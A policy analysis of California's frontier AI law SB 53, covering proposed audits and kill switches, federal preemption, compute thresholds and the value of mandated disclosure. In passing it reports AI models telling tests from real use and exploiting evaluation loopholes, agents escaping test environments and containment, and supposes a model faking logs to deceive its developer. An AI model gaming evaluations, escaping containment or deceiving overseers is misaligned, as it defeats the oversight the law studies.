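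Kuang reports that Newsom's order of 18 September revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The order gave the Government Operations Agency and Cal OES until 16 November to recommend how the state could require outside evaluation of models, independent verification of safety frameworks and a "kill switch" for emergencies. It also directed agencies to speed up work on the two audit laws.

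#### The November recommendations

The resulting report would replace much of the discretion the Act leaves to developers. The Governor of California's announcement proposes that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards for all AI companies. The proposal would also require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The word "all" is surprising because it could include the small firms that SB 53 mostly exempts, though a bill could restore that exemption.

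Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes a possible system of outside oversight in which the state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise. The state would also consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting developers choose their own, which would remove much of the pressure on auditors to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing that auditors were under this "soft pressure" because they wanted to keep working with the laboratories.

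Other recommendations would shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees.

Developers of large systems would have to show that they could shut down their models. The state could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Shutdowns would work best for models that run on the developer's own servers. The Assembly committee's staff noted in July 2025 that a developer cannot fully shut down a model after publishing its weights, because other people have copies.

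The most novel proposal would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. It would also require developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. The disclosure rule looks easier to apply than the cap. If the cap covered only work done "without human input", a company might avoid it by having one employee approve each design, even if that employee didn't understand it.

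These recommendations address verification, standards and emergency powers, three of the four gaps that Americans for Responsible Innovation identified. They do not settle what the baseline standards should contain, which is the hardest practical question. The report suggests referring to national and international standards, but a general management standard would constrain a developer much less than a limit on risk would.

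#### The prospects for legislation

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), he said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety", much as the committee's staff argued in 2025. The article quotes only supporters and is based on material from the governor's office, so it is poor evidence of how much opposition a bill would face. Anthropic said it was encouraged by the report's treatment of independent evaluation.

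The first bill was introduced on 7 December, when legislators returned to Sacramento. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) announces it as AB 1, co-sponsored by the Secure AI Project and Encode. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that it would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. If the bill passes with those provisions, a developer like Birch would have a third-party auditor inside the company, and whether it could still choose a threshold of 50 points would depend on the standards the auditor had to apply.

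## Deference to federal rules and the updating of definitions

California may soon add to the Act, and federal rules could replace parts of it. One clause lets a developer report incidents under a federal standard instead of the state's. Under other clauses, the Act does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it conflicts with a federal contract. The Act also requires a yearly review of whether its definitions still cover the right models and companies.

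### How a federal rule can replace incident reporting

The procedure is in section 22757.13(h) to (j), as reproduced by AGORA:

1. Cal OES may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document must set standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require any report to California.
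2. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to Cal OES.
3. The developer then counts as complying with California's incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer breaches the federal standard, it violates the Act.
5. If the federal document stops meeting the conditions, Cal OES must revoke the designation. A developer can also withdraw its own declaration. Either way, California's reporting rules apply again.

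Suppose Cal OES designates a federal rule with a 72-hour incident-reporting deadline, and a developer declares that it will follow that rule. The developer discovers an incident on 1 June and reports it on 10 June. The report would have been on time under California's 15-day rule, but the developer has violated the Act because the federal deadline was 4 June.

The Act does not explain how to decide whether two standards are substantially equivalent. A federal rule with a 72-hour deadline that covered only cyberattacks would require faster reporting than California's rule but would be much narrower, so it should probably not count as equivalent. It is harder to judge a federal rule that gave developers 30 days but also covered harmless losses of control, which California's rule does not cover.

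A voluntary federal standard can qualify because the Act accepts guidance documents. Once a developer declares that it will follow the guidance, a breach violates state law, even though the federal government could not punish it. Whether the breach carries a penalty is less certain, because the Act's list of punishable conduct includes failing to report an incident but not every breach of a federal document. For example, a large developer that reported on time but ignored a federal instruction to keep its activity logs for a year might violate the Act without owing a penalty.

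#### What the federal standard does not replace

A developer that follows a designated federal standard counts as complying with "this section", which means only section 22757.13. Section 22757.12 contains the duties to publish a framework and transparency reports, and to send Cal OES summaries of internal-use risks. The developer would still have to meet those duties, however strict the federal standard was.

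The 24-hour rule for imminent dangers and the 15-day rule are both in section 22757.13, so a federal standard could replace both. A federal document with no deadline for urgent cases would therefore be a poor substitute.

The state could also lose information. If developers reported only to a federal agency, Cal OES might never see the reports, and its yearly report could omit those incidents because it covers only incidents Cal OES has reviewed. The Attorney General could sue over a missed federal report, but would first have to learn that it was missing. The Act does not require the federal agency to share information with the state, and a state law could not force it to.

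### Whether the federal order of June 2026 would qualify

President Trump signed an executive order on cybersecurity threats from frontier models on 2 June 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) describes three parts of the order: a clearinghouse where government and industry find and fix software flaws, a classified process for deciding which models are "covered frontier models", and a voluntary framework for their developers. Under the framework, a developer may give the government access to a model before release and work with it to choose the trusted partners who get early access.

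The table applies California's conditions to the voluntary framework as the law firm describes it.

| Condition | Does the framework meet it? |
|---|---|
| It is a federal law, regulation or guidance document | Probably, if an agency sets it out in a written document |
| It contains standards for reporting critical safety incidents | No, it deals with access before release |
| Those standards are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter | No, because there are none to compare |
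| Its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk | Arguably, for cyberattacks |

The framework would fail because it has no incident reporting, not because it is voluntary. The clearinghouse would not make up for this, because it deals with software flaws in general, and a model that faked its logs to deceive its developer would not be such a flaw.

The framework could qualify if the government added a page asking developers to report the Act's four kinds of incident within 15 days, and imminent dangers within 24 hours. Even then, if the reporting standard applied only to "covered" models and the classified process kept the list of those models secret, the public could not tell which developers the standard applied to.

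Cal OES does not appear to have designated any federal rules, and it has had few to choose from. In his order of 18 September, Governor Newsom complained that federal action was "not forthcoming".

### Preemption, federal contracts and local rules

Three further clauses, in section 5 of the bill, limit where the Act applies.

One clause says the Act does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". The US Constitution already makes valid federal law override conflicting state law, so this clause mostly restates what would happen anyway. But the words "to the extent" limit its effect to the preempted parts. If Congress preempted only the incident reporting rules, the rest of the Act would still apply. Another clause similarly preserves the rest of the Act if a court strikes down one part.

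Preemption generally requires an act of Congress or a rule that a federal agency makes under authority from Congress. A presidential order telling officials to oppose state laws does not by itself override those laws.

Federal authorities can also intervene without displacing the Act. Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the company said the government had ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Faegre Drinker reports that Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer. Neither the order nor the shutdown conflicted with the Act, which does not require developers to offer a model.

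Under the second clause, any part of the Act that "strictly conflicts" with a frontier developer's contract with a federal body does not apply. If a defence contract forbade a developer from telling anyone outside the military about failures of a model it supplies, the developer would not have to tell Cal OES about a critical safety incident that model caused. It would still need a framework and would still have to report incidents involving its other models. A mere request for discretion in the contract would not strictly conflict with the Act.

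The exemption does not require the secrecy to be necessary. A developer could ask the federal body for a broad confidentiality term and, if the body agreed, rely on it. Strict conflicts should be rare for published documents, because the Act already allows redactions that are necessary to protect national security or comply with federal law.

The third clause displaces any city, county or local agency rule adopted on or after 1 January 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. For example, San Francisco could not require OpenAI to hire an outside auditor for biological risks, but it could still limit noise from a data centre or decide which chatbots its own staff may use.

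### The federal campaign against state AI laws

The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of AI since before the Act took effect. On 11 December 2025, the president signed the order "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* says the order is based on the belief that a patchwork of state rules holds back innovation more than one light national standard would. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) argues that California had the most to lose, because it had passed more AI regulations than any other state since 2016.

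Under the order, the Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026 and refer them to the Justice Department. The order also led the U.S. Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, which the Department of Justice memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) announced to staff on 9 January.

#### The Colorado lawsuit

The best-known case so far concerns Colorado's AI law, the only one the December order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The law required developers and users of AI to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the case later that month. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains the department's argument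 that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring discrimination in some cases and allowing it in others.

On 27 April a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law until the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction. In May the state replaced the law with a much narrower one. The lawsuit may have sped up the change, but it was not the only cause, because a state working group had proposed the new wording in March, before xAI sued.

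The case is a warning to other states, but its arguments would be hard to apply to SB 53. The equal protection argument depended on how Colorado's law treated race, sex and other characteristics, which SB 53 does not mention. The Department of Justice also accused Colorado of forcing models "to produce false results", but SB 53 does not regulate a model's answers. A challenge to SB 53 would need a different theory, perhaps that it compels companies to speak or burdens interstate commerce too heavily.

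No lawsuit against SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026. xAI would have been an obvious plaintiff, since the Act almost certainly covers it and it had already sued Colorado, but it published a framework under the Act.

#### Bills in Congress

Congress is a more serious threat to the Act than the task force, because it can override a state law without proving it unconstitutional. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with state laws on frontier models. Trahan's office said the California, New York and Illinois laws would be "federalized" and state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the standards. But Roll Call (2026) noted that the draft did not distinguish between federalising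 a law and preempting it.

After critics objected that the draft would override too much state law, Obernolte and Lori Trahan rewrote it as the FRONTIER Act and introduced it on 23 July. Trahan's office says the new version preempts state law only on the catastrophic-risk issues that the federal framework addresses. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement.

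This change does little to preserve SB 53, because catastrophic risk is the law's whole subject. The parts most likely to survive would be any duties the federal framework left out. If the final bill did not address internal use, for instance, California could argue that developers still had to send their summaries to Cal OES.

Replacing SB 53 with federal rules would not necessarily weaken regulation. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the federal bill would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, incident reporting and independent audits, the last of which SB 53 does not require. The greater loss for California might be the ability to adopt stricter rules of its own. If the federal framework addressed emergencies, it could also preempt a state power to shut down a dangerous model.

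Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", in the words of Newsroom America. A floor would let states add an audit or a shorter deadline to the national minimum, which a ceiling would prohibit. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, prefers uniform standards to "a fifty-state patchwork", according to a release from Jay Obernolte's office.

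Designation by Cal OES is more useful for a federal standard that leaves state law in place. The incident-reporting part of the bill seems well suited to designation, but if Congress passed the bill with its preemption clause, California's reporting duty would probably disappear, leaving no state duty for the federal rule to replace.

The bill had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, but by early September it had only been referred to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new session begins in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to remain a patchwork but thinks the election could bring a federal standard. That standard would still need President Trump's signature, or enough votes to override his veto.

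### The yearly review of definitions

The Act's own definitions could also make it less useful, even if Congress does nothing. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update three of them:

- "Frontier model", so that it applies to models at the frontier of AI development.
- "Frontier developer", so that it applies to developers who are themselves at the frontier.
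- "Large frontier developer", so that it applies to well-resourced frontier developers.

The review does not extend to the definitions of catastrophic risk or critical safety incident, although the disputes of 2026 were largely about the second. The department must weigh five factors:

1. Similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules. If a federal law or regulation defines the same thing, the department must align with it as far as the Act's purposes allow.
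2. The views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
3. Whether a person can tell before training or deploying a model that the Act will cover them.
4. How simple it is to work out who is covered.
5. Whether outsiders can verify the answer.

The first factor gives Congress some influence even without preemption. The FRONTIER Act would base coverage on a developer's spending on AI research and development. If it became law, the department would have to consider doing the same. The June order's classified process carries less weight because an executive order is neither a statute nor an agency regulation. A secret list would also be almost impossible to reconcile with the third and fifth factors.

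#### Why the compute threshold may age

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Singer and Phillips-Robins warned in 2025 that such gains could put more capable, riskier models below 10^26 operations. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* puts the usual rate of improvement at a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. If that continued, the computing needed to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in January 2026 would be:

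operations needed after *t* months = 10^26 ÷ 2^(*t*/16)

By January 2028, a developer could match that model with about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. By January 2030, it would need only 1.25 × 10^25, an eighth of the original. The developer would then have no duties under the Act for a model as dangerous as one the Act covered four years earlier. The 16-month figure is a rough historical average, so these dates could easily be wrong by a year or more, but the downward trend in the computation needed is hard to dispute.

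Distillation can produce the same result sooner. The small model in the earlier example learned from a frontier model's output, and its own training took only 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Even a threshold lowered to 10^25 would not cover it. The Legislature could also count the frontier model's training, but outsiders often cannot tell which model another learned from.

The threshold is also becoming too low relative to the largest training runs. If these keep growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates they have since 2020, those of 2028 will be 25 times the size of those of 2026. Based on the speculative estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 operations for Mythos 5, the largest runs of 2028 would use about 3 × 10^28. A company that trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations that year would be using less than 1% of the leaders' computing, yet it would still be a frontier developer, even though the Legislature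 wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier.

Raising the threshold would keep the Act focused on the frontier, as the department's instructions require, but would exempt more models that are dangerous in absolute terms. Lowering it would cover more of those models but weaken the focus on the frontier, so no single threshold can achieve both aims. The instructions favour raising it, which would leave models behind the frontier to a separate law.

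#### Alternatives to the current thresholds

The department could recommend measuring something else. The table compares some possibilities using the last three factors.

| Measure | Can a developer tell in advance? | Is it simple? | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, with a new number | Usually | Yes | Only by estimating |
| A share of the largest known training run | No, because a rival's larger run could change the answer | Fairly | Only by estimating |
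| Scores on tests of dangerous abilities | No, because the developer must train the model first | No | Partly, after release |
| Spending on AI research and development | Usually | Fairly | Partly, from published accounts |

Test scores come closest to measuring danger, but a developer would get them too late and could choose easy tests or test carelessly. Compute is still the most practical way to identify a model in advance. Combining the two might work better, with compute as the first filter and test scores used to add unusually capable smaller models.

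Spending would be a good way to identify well-resourced developers, though it cannot identify a particular model. Under the present $500 million revenue test, a laboratory that had raised $3 billion from investors and sold nothing would have only the lighter duties unless it had an affiliate with enough revenue, even though the definition is meant to capture companies with plenty of money.

#### What happens to the recommendations

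The department can only recommend changes to the definitions. The September 2025 amendments removed the Attorney General's power to update them, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so the Legislature must pass a bill for every change. This gives companies more certainty and keeps a politically sensitive decision with elected members, but it is slow. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, when the figures behind the recommendation would be a year out of date.

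In August 2026, the state's online list of agency reports showed no filing from the department under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. No draft or call for public comment was known by early December, less than a month before the deadline. The Act requires the department to consider stakeholders' views but not to publish a draft or hold a hearing, so it may have consulted people privately.

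Legislators might act without waiting for the department's recommendations. The ASSURE Act and the Governor of California's November proposals could each bring more companies under the state's rules, and either could make the review's first recommendations obsolete within months.

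## Whether disclosure produces useful evidence

The Legislature can improve the Act's definitions and other rules only if it knows what frontier models can do and how well developers control them. The Act is supposed to provide this information. Its first eleven months offer some evidence of whether it does, but much of that evidence came from outside the Act's reporting channels.

### The case for a disclosure law

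The Working Group based its argument on the evidence dilemma. If legislators had required every developer to install a particular biological filter in 2025, and the filter turned out to be easy to bypass, companies might have had to maintain a useless safeguard for years. But if legislators had waited for proof that a model could help someone make a weapon, that proof might have come from an attack.

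The state can require disclosure before anyone knows which safeguards work. Bommasani and colleagues call this kind of law "evidence-generating policy". Developers hold most of the evidence, and the law makes them share it so that the state can write better rules. The information also helps the government decide which AI products to buy and which companies to investigate.

Under "trust but verify", developers choose their own tests and safeguards, while outside evaluators, whistleblowers and incident reports provide a check on their claims. Bommasani and colleagues considered transparency often insufficient without such checks. The Legislature enacted SB 53 without the outside audits, so the law relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims.

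Singer, Bateman and colleagues make much the same argument in the Carnegie report of November 2026. They describe the approach as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims, which is generous to SB 53, since the Act gives Cal OES no express power to test a model or inspect the assessment behind a summary. But they also want California to strengthen outside evaluation, and write that the Act "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

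The Carnegie report doesn't provide independent support for the Working Group's idea. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both reports, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the Working Group and now works at Anthropic, helped write Carnegie's. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, is better evidence of wider support. The free-market think tank considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

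#### Tobacco and energy

The Working Group's main historical example is tobacco. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, including a 1954 study that found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm in their own research but publicly emphasised uncertainty. The first federal regulation, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each packet that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for this wording and against stronger warnings, such as the skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. Much of what they knew became public only through decades of lawsuits.

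The energy industry also had good evidence early. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute predicted that carbon dioxide concentrations could rise 25% by 2000. ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled global warming quite accurately, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the public needs access to what companies know and that someone independent must check how companies present it. They do not claim that AI developers have the same motives as tobacco or oil companies.

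The analogy to tobacco and oil companies is also weaker because those companies already had fairly conclusive evidence in their files, so publishing it would have told people most of what they needed to know. An AI developer may not know whether its model could help a terrorist, and if nobody has produced evidence on that question, disclosure can't reveal it.

The law behind the 1966 cigarette warning label required companies to disclose a risk but not most of what they knew about it, and weaker federal regulation then preempted stronger state efforts. Congress could likewise preempt California's law with a weaker federal one.

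### The steps from a test to a better rule

For the argument to work, five things have to happen:

1. Developers run tests that can reveal dangers.
2. They report the results truthfully.
3. Outsiders can compare the reports.
4. Someone competent reads them.
5. Lawmakers or developers change what they do.

If each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of dangers would lead to a response (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The 80% is invented, but the calculation shows how a law could work fairly well at every step and still fail most of the time.

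#### Whether the tests are informative

Testing has become less reliable as models have improved. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 showed signs of test awareness, which suggests that this is still a problem.

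Tests have nevertheless produced useful evidence. Anthropic's biological tests, for example, helped justify extra safeguards. But one of the most important discoveries of 2026 came by accident, when OpenAI set out to test only its agents' hacking skill and the attack on Hugging Face showed that the company could not contain them.

#### Whether the reports are truthful

No court has found that a developer made a false statement under the Act. The most worrying allegation, from the California Attorney General, is that OpenAI lost control of its agents far more often than it had publicly disclosed.

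The evidence does not support the stronger claim in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a short forum post, that companies' risk reports consistently underestimate threats. METR's review of Anthropic's internal data, for instance, supported the company's overall conclusion about catastrophic risk, though not every judgement behind it. However, Anthropic volunteered for this review, and a company with something to hide would be much less likely to do so.

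#### Whether anyone can compare them

The California Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in the Act's findings. The Act makes reporting mandatory but does little to standardise it, since it prescribes no tests, units or headings.

Suppose three developers assess whether their models can help with dangerous virology. One reports a score of 58%, another places its model in the second of three tiers, and the third says the risk is low. All three summaries could be honest, but a reader could not tell which model was the most dangerous. Charnock and colleagues suggest studying templates that would make reports on internal use easier to compare without dictating too much of their content.

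The same problem exists outside catastrophic risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks. The standardised data needed to track progress on fairness, privacy and explainability does not exist.

#### Whether anyone competent reads them

METR, MCNAIR and the GovAI researcher all identified specific weaknesses in the public documents, and a note in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex led to the first public accusation under the Act.

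The Working Group holds that disclosure should often be public because citizens, journalists and academics are frequently the first to notice harm. The usefulness of the confidential documents as evidence depends on whether Cal OES has the capacity to analyse them, which is doubtful.

#### Whether anything changes

Disclosure influenced policy before the Act. In June 2025, the Working Group concluded that evidence of severe risks had grown, relying partly on what developers had published about their own models. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. The Working Group's report then shaped SB 53.

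That is good evidence that disclosure can lead to new rules. But those disclosures were voluntary, so it does not show how much a legal requirement adds.

California's policy shifted again in late 2026, mainly in response to incidents. When announcing the November recommendations, the Governor cited dozens of cases in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The public had learned about such cases from Hugging Face, voluntary statements by the developers and METR's research. Cal OES was consulted on the recommendations, so confidential filings may have influenced them, but there is no public evidence of this.

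Legislators also need time to turn new evidence into law. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless legislators use a faster route, such as an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote. If the Legislature responded to the Hugging Face attack with an ordinary bill passed in autumn 2027, the new rule would take effect about a year and a half after the attack.

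It is harder still to tell whether disclosure has made developers more careful. OpenAI says it improved safety after the summer, but the attack itself gave the company an obvious reason to do so. No known study has isolated the Act's effect on any developer's behaviour.

### Measuring disclosure before and after the Act

#### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running measure of openness among AI developers. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that the first edition, in October 2023, scored 10 developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose what they pay data workers. The average score was 37 out of 100. Six months later, the researchers scored 14 developers on the same indicators.

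Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that AI developers' average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. The researchers changed the indicators for 2025, so the lower average does not necessarily mean that companies published less. The rise from 2023 to 2024 is also hard to interpret, because the researchers searched for public information themselves in 2023 but relied on reports submitted by developers in 2024.

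*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline from just before the Act took effect. No 2026 edition was known by early December. A new edition would be an imperfect test of SB 53, because the index covers many subjects, such as training data and labour, that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies selling mainly to other businesses were considerably more transparent in 2025 than companies that served only consumers or both consumers and businesses. One possible reason is that business customers ask for more information before they buy. If so, a legal disclosure requirement may matter most for companies whose customers don't ask for this information.

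#### Changes that developers do not announce

The only known measure of disclosure both before and after January 2026 concerns companies' safety frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of these frameworks, commitment by commitment. For each material change, Zhu checked whether a reader would learn of it from the company's own account of the revision. The account might be a changelog, a blog post or a "redline", a marked-up copy showing every edit.

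Some accounts identify a change only vaguely, so Zhu calculated two rates:

strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Eight revisions came with an account of the changes but no redline. They contained 392 material changes, of which companies did not mention 118 and only partly announced another 134. The lenient rate, which counts only the unmentioned changes, was 30%, and the strict rate, which adds the partly announced ones, was 64% (252 of 392).

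Google DeepMind once had a threshold for AI that substantially accelerated research relative to 2020–2024, "e.g. 2x". A later version removed the figure and referred only to "historical rates". The company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, so readers of the announcement might reasonably have expected a more precise threshold.

Companies were also less open about weakening their commitments. On the strict measure, they failed to announce 70% of changes that weakened, removed or moved a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Zhu does not infer that they hid anything deliberately, since changelog writers may be more interested in what is new.

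The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before the Act took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards. This does not show that the Act made disclosure worse, because only two companies appear in both groups. Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. In addition, Anthropic's later revision was to its voluntary policy, which the Act's rule on justifying changes does not cover.

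The findings on xAI are more troubling. Zhu counted 44 material changes between its December 2025 and June 2026 frameworks, 24 of which weakened, removed or moved a commitment, but found no account of the revision. If xAI published none, that is hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement to publish a justification for a material modification.

Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions. Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts from the website that hosts the framework, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

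Zhu's method also has weaknesses. Claude models did the first round of coding and most of the reliability checks, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was fully or only partly announced. They agreed much more about whether a company had mentioned the change at all, so the lenient rate is more reliable.

#### What nobody has measured

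| Measure | Before 2026 | Since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average transparency score | 37 (2023), 58 (2024), 40 (2025) | No known score |
| Framework changes not fully announced | 60% | 67% |
| Quality of system cards, scored consistently | No known data | No known data |
| Incident reports sent to Cal OES | No duty to report | No published count |
| Internal-use summaries sent to Cal OES | No duty to report | No published count |

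The lack of data on system cards is especially unfortunate because most readers learn about a model's risks from them. Researchers could take each developer's last card of 2025 and first card of 2026 and ask several readers the same questions about both, such as whether the developer specified what result would have crossed the threshold and explained how much access outside testers had. An improvement might still be due to European rules or to more dangerous models, so the researchers would also need to compare these cards with those of developers the Act does not cover.

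A study of another California disclosure law shows that outsiders can check whether companies publish what the law requires. *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026) examined the websites of all 522 registered data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, to see whether each had published a privacy policy and figures on people's requests before and after a July 2025 reporting deadline. The researchers could not verify that the published figures exactly matched those the brokers sent to the state's registry. Outsiders cannot make that comparison for SB 53's internal-use summaries because the state's copies are secret.

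The state's first yearly report may provide the missing information about incidents, but the Act does not require Cal OES to publish even the number of internal-use summaries it receives. If the agency keeps a list of filing dates, a journalist might be able to obtain it, which would at least show whether developers were filing.

### Objections to disclosure

#### Developers may test less

A developer that has to publish its results has a reason not to look for bad ones. Suppose a test has a 20% chance of revealing an ability that would delay a release and cost the developer $40 million. Skipping the test saves the developer $8 million on average. The penalty for skipping it is at most $1 million for a single violation, and applies only if the developer promised the test in its framework.

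The Working Group replied that a company could reduce its exposure to lawsuits by disclosing good safety practices and letting outsiders verify them. But *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes the opposite incentive under AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. An honest disclosure might help someone sue for breach of copyright or privacy, while the penalty for failing to disclose is at most $2,500 per violation. A developer might therefore rationally choose not to comply.

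Both arguments can be right, because disclosure protects a careful developer but exposes one that has done something wrong or has found a danger and not dealt with it. The incentive to avoid testing is therefore strongest for the developers whose results the state most needs. Anthropic's long system cards show no sign that it has cut back on testing, but nobody outside a company can count the tests it decided not to run. Required tests or outside evaluators would address this problem better than a stricter duty to publish.

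#### Documents may become formulaic

Companies may learn to write documents that satisfy lawyers but inform no one. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses "safetywashing", in which a company makes itself look safe by publishing information or meeting formal metrics that do little to improve safety. The paper recommends aiming disclosure rules at real safety outcomes and adding outside audits and independent benchmarks.

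A stricter template would make reports easier to compare but could also encourage box-ticking. It would help to ask a few questions that are hard to answer with stock phrases, such as what test result would have stopped the release.

#### Confidential summaries inform few people

The internal-use summaries could have almost no effect, even if their evidence is excellent, because so few people may see them. Attackers could exploit some of the details, but that does not justify withholding whole summaries.

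New York's RAISE Act also requires confidential quarterly reports on internal use, so developers could use much of the same material for both states and for a redacted public version. Charnock and colleagues expect each additional report to cost relatively little once a developer has set up the process, though they have not analysed the costs in detail.

#### Compelled publication may violate free speech

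The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts usually let a state require companies to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their products, but they are much stricter when a law forces a company to express views on a contested subject. In 2024, for example, a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X in its challenge to a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech.

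A developer could argue that SB 53 forces it to take a position on whether AI might cause a catastrophe. The state could reply that the Act concerns a company's own products and procedures, and lets the company choose what to say about them. This reply seems strong for release dates and test results but weaker for judgements about how serious a risk is. The confidential reports are probably easier to defend than the public ones, though they still compel a company to speak. No court has decided this question for SB 53.

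### What officials and researchers say is missing

California officials concluded from the law's first year that companies should not set their own baseline standards. Nick Maduros, who heads the Government Operations Agency, said recent events showed that "more oversight and transparency are urgently needed". Governor Newsom accused President Trump of allowing "the fox to guard the henhouse" by leaving regulation to the companies. California's law also leaves some regulation to companies, which is presumably why Newsom's administration wants independent testing.

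Singer, Bateman and colleagues are more positive about the Act. They want better incident reporting and evaluation, and they also want California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

Zhu's proposal is narrower and would be easy to adopt. California requires a developer to explain why it changed its framework, and the EU's code of practice requires signatories to describe how and why they changed theirs. Zhu would require developers to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. A redline would satisfy the requirement. When Zhu checked one of Anthropic's redlined revisions in full, the redline marked all five material changes, while the written summaries published with it omitted two.
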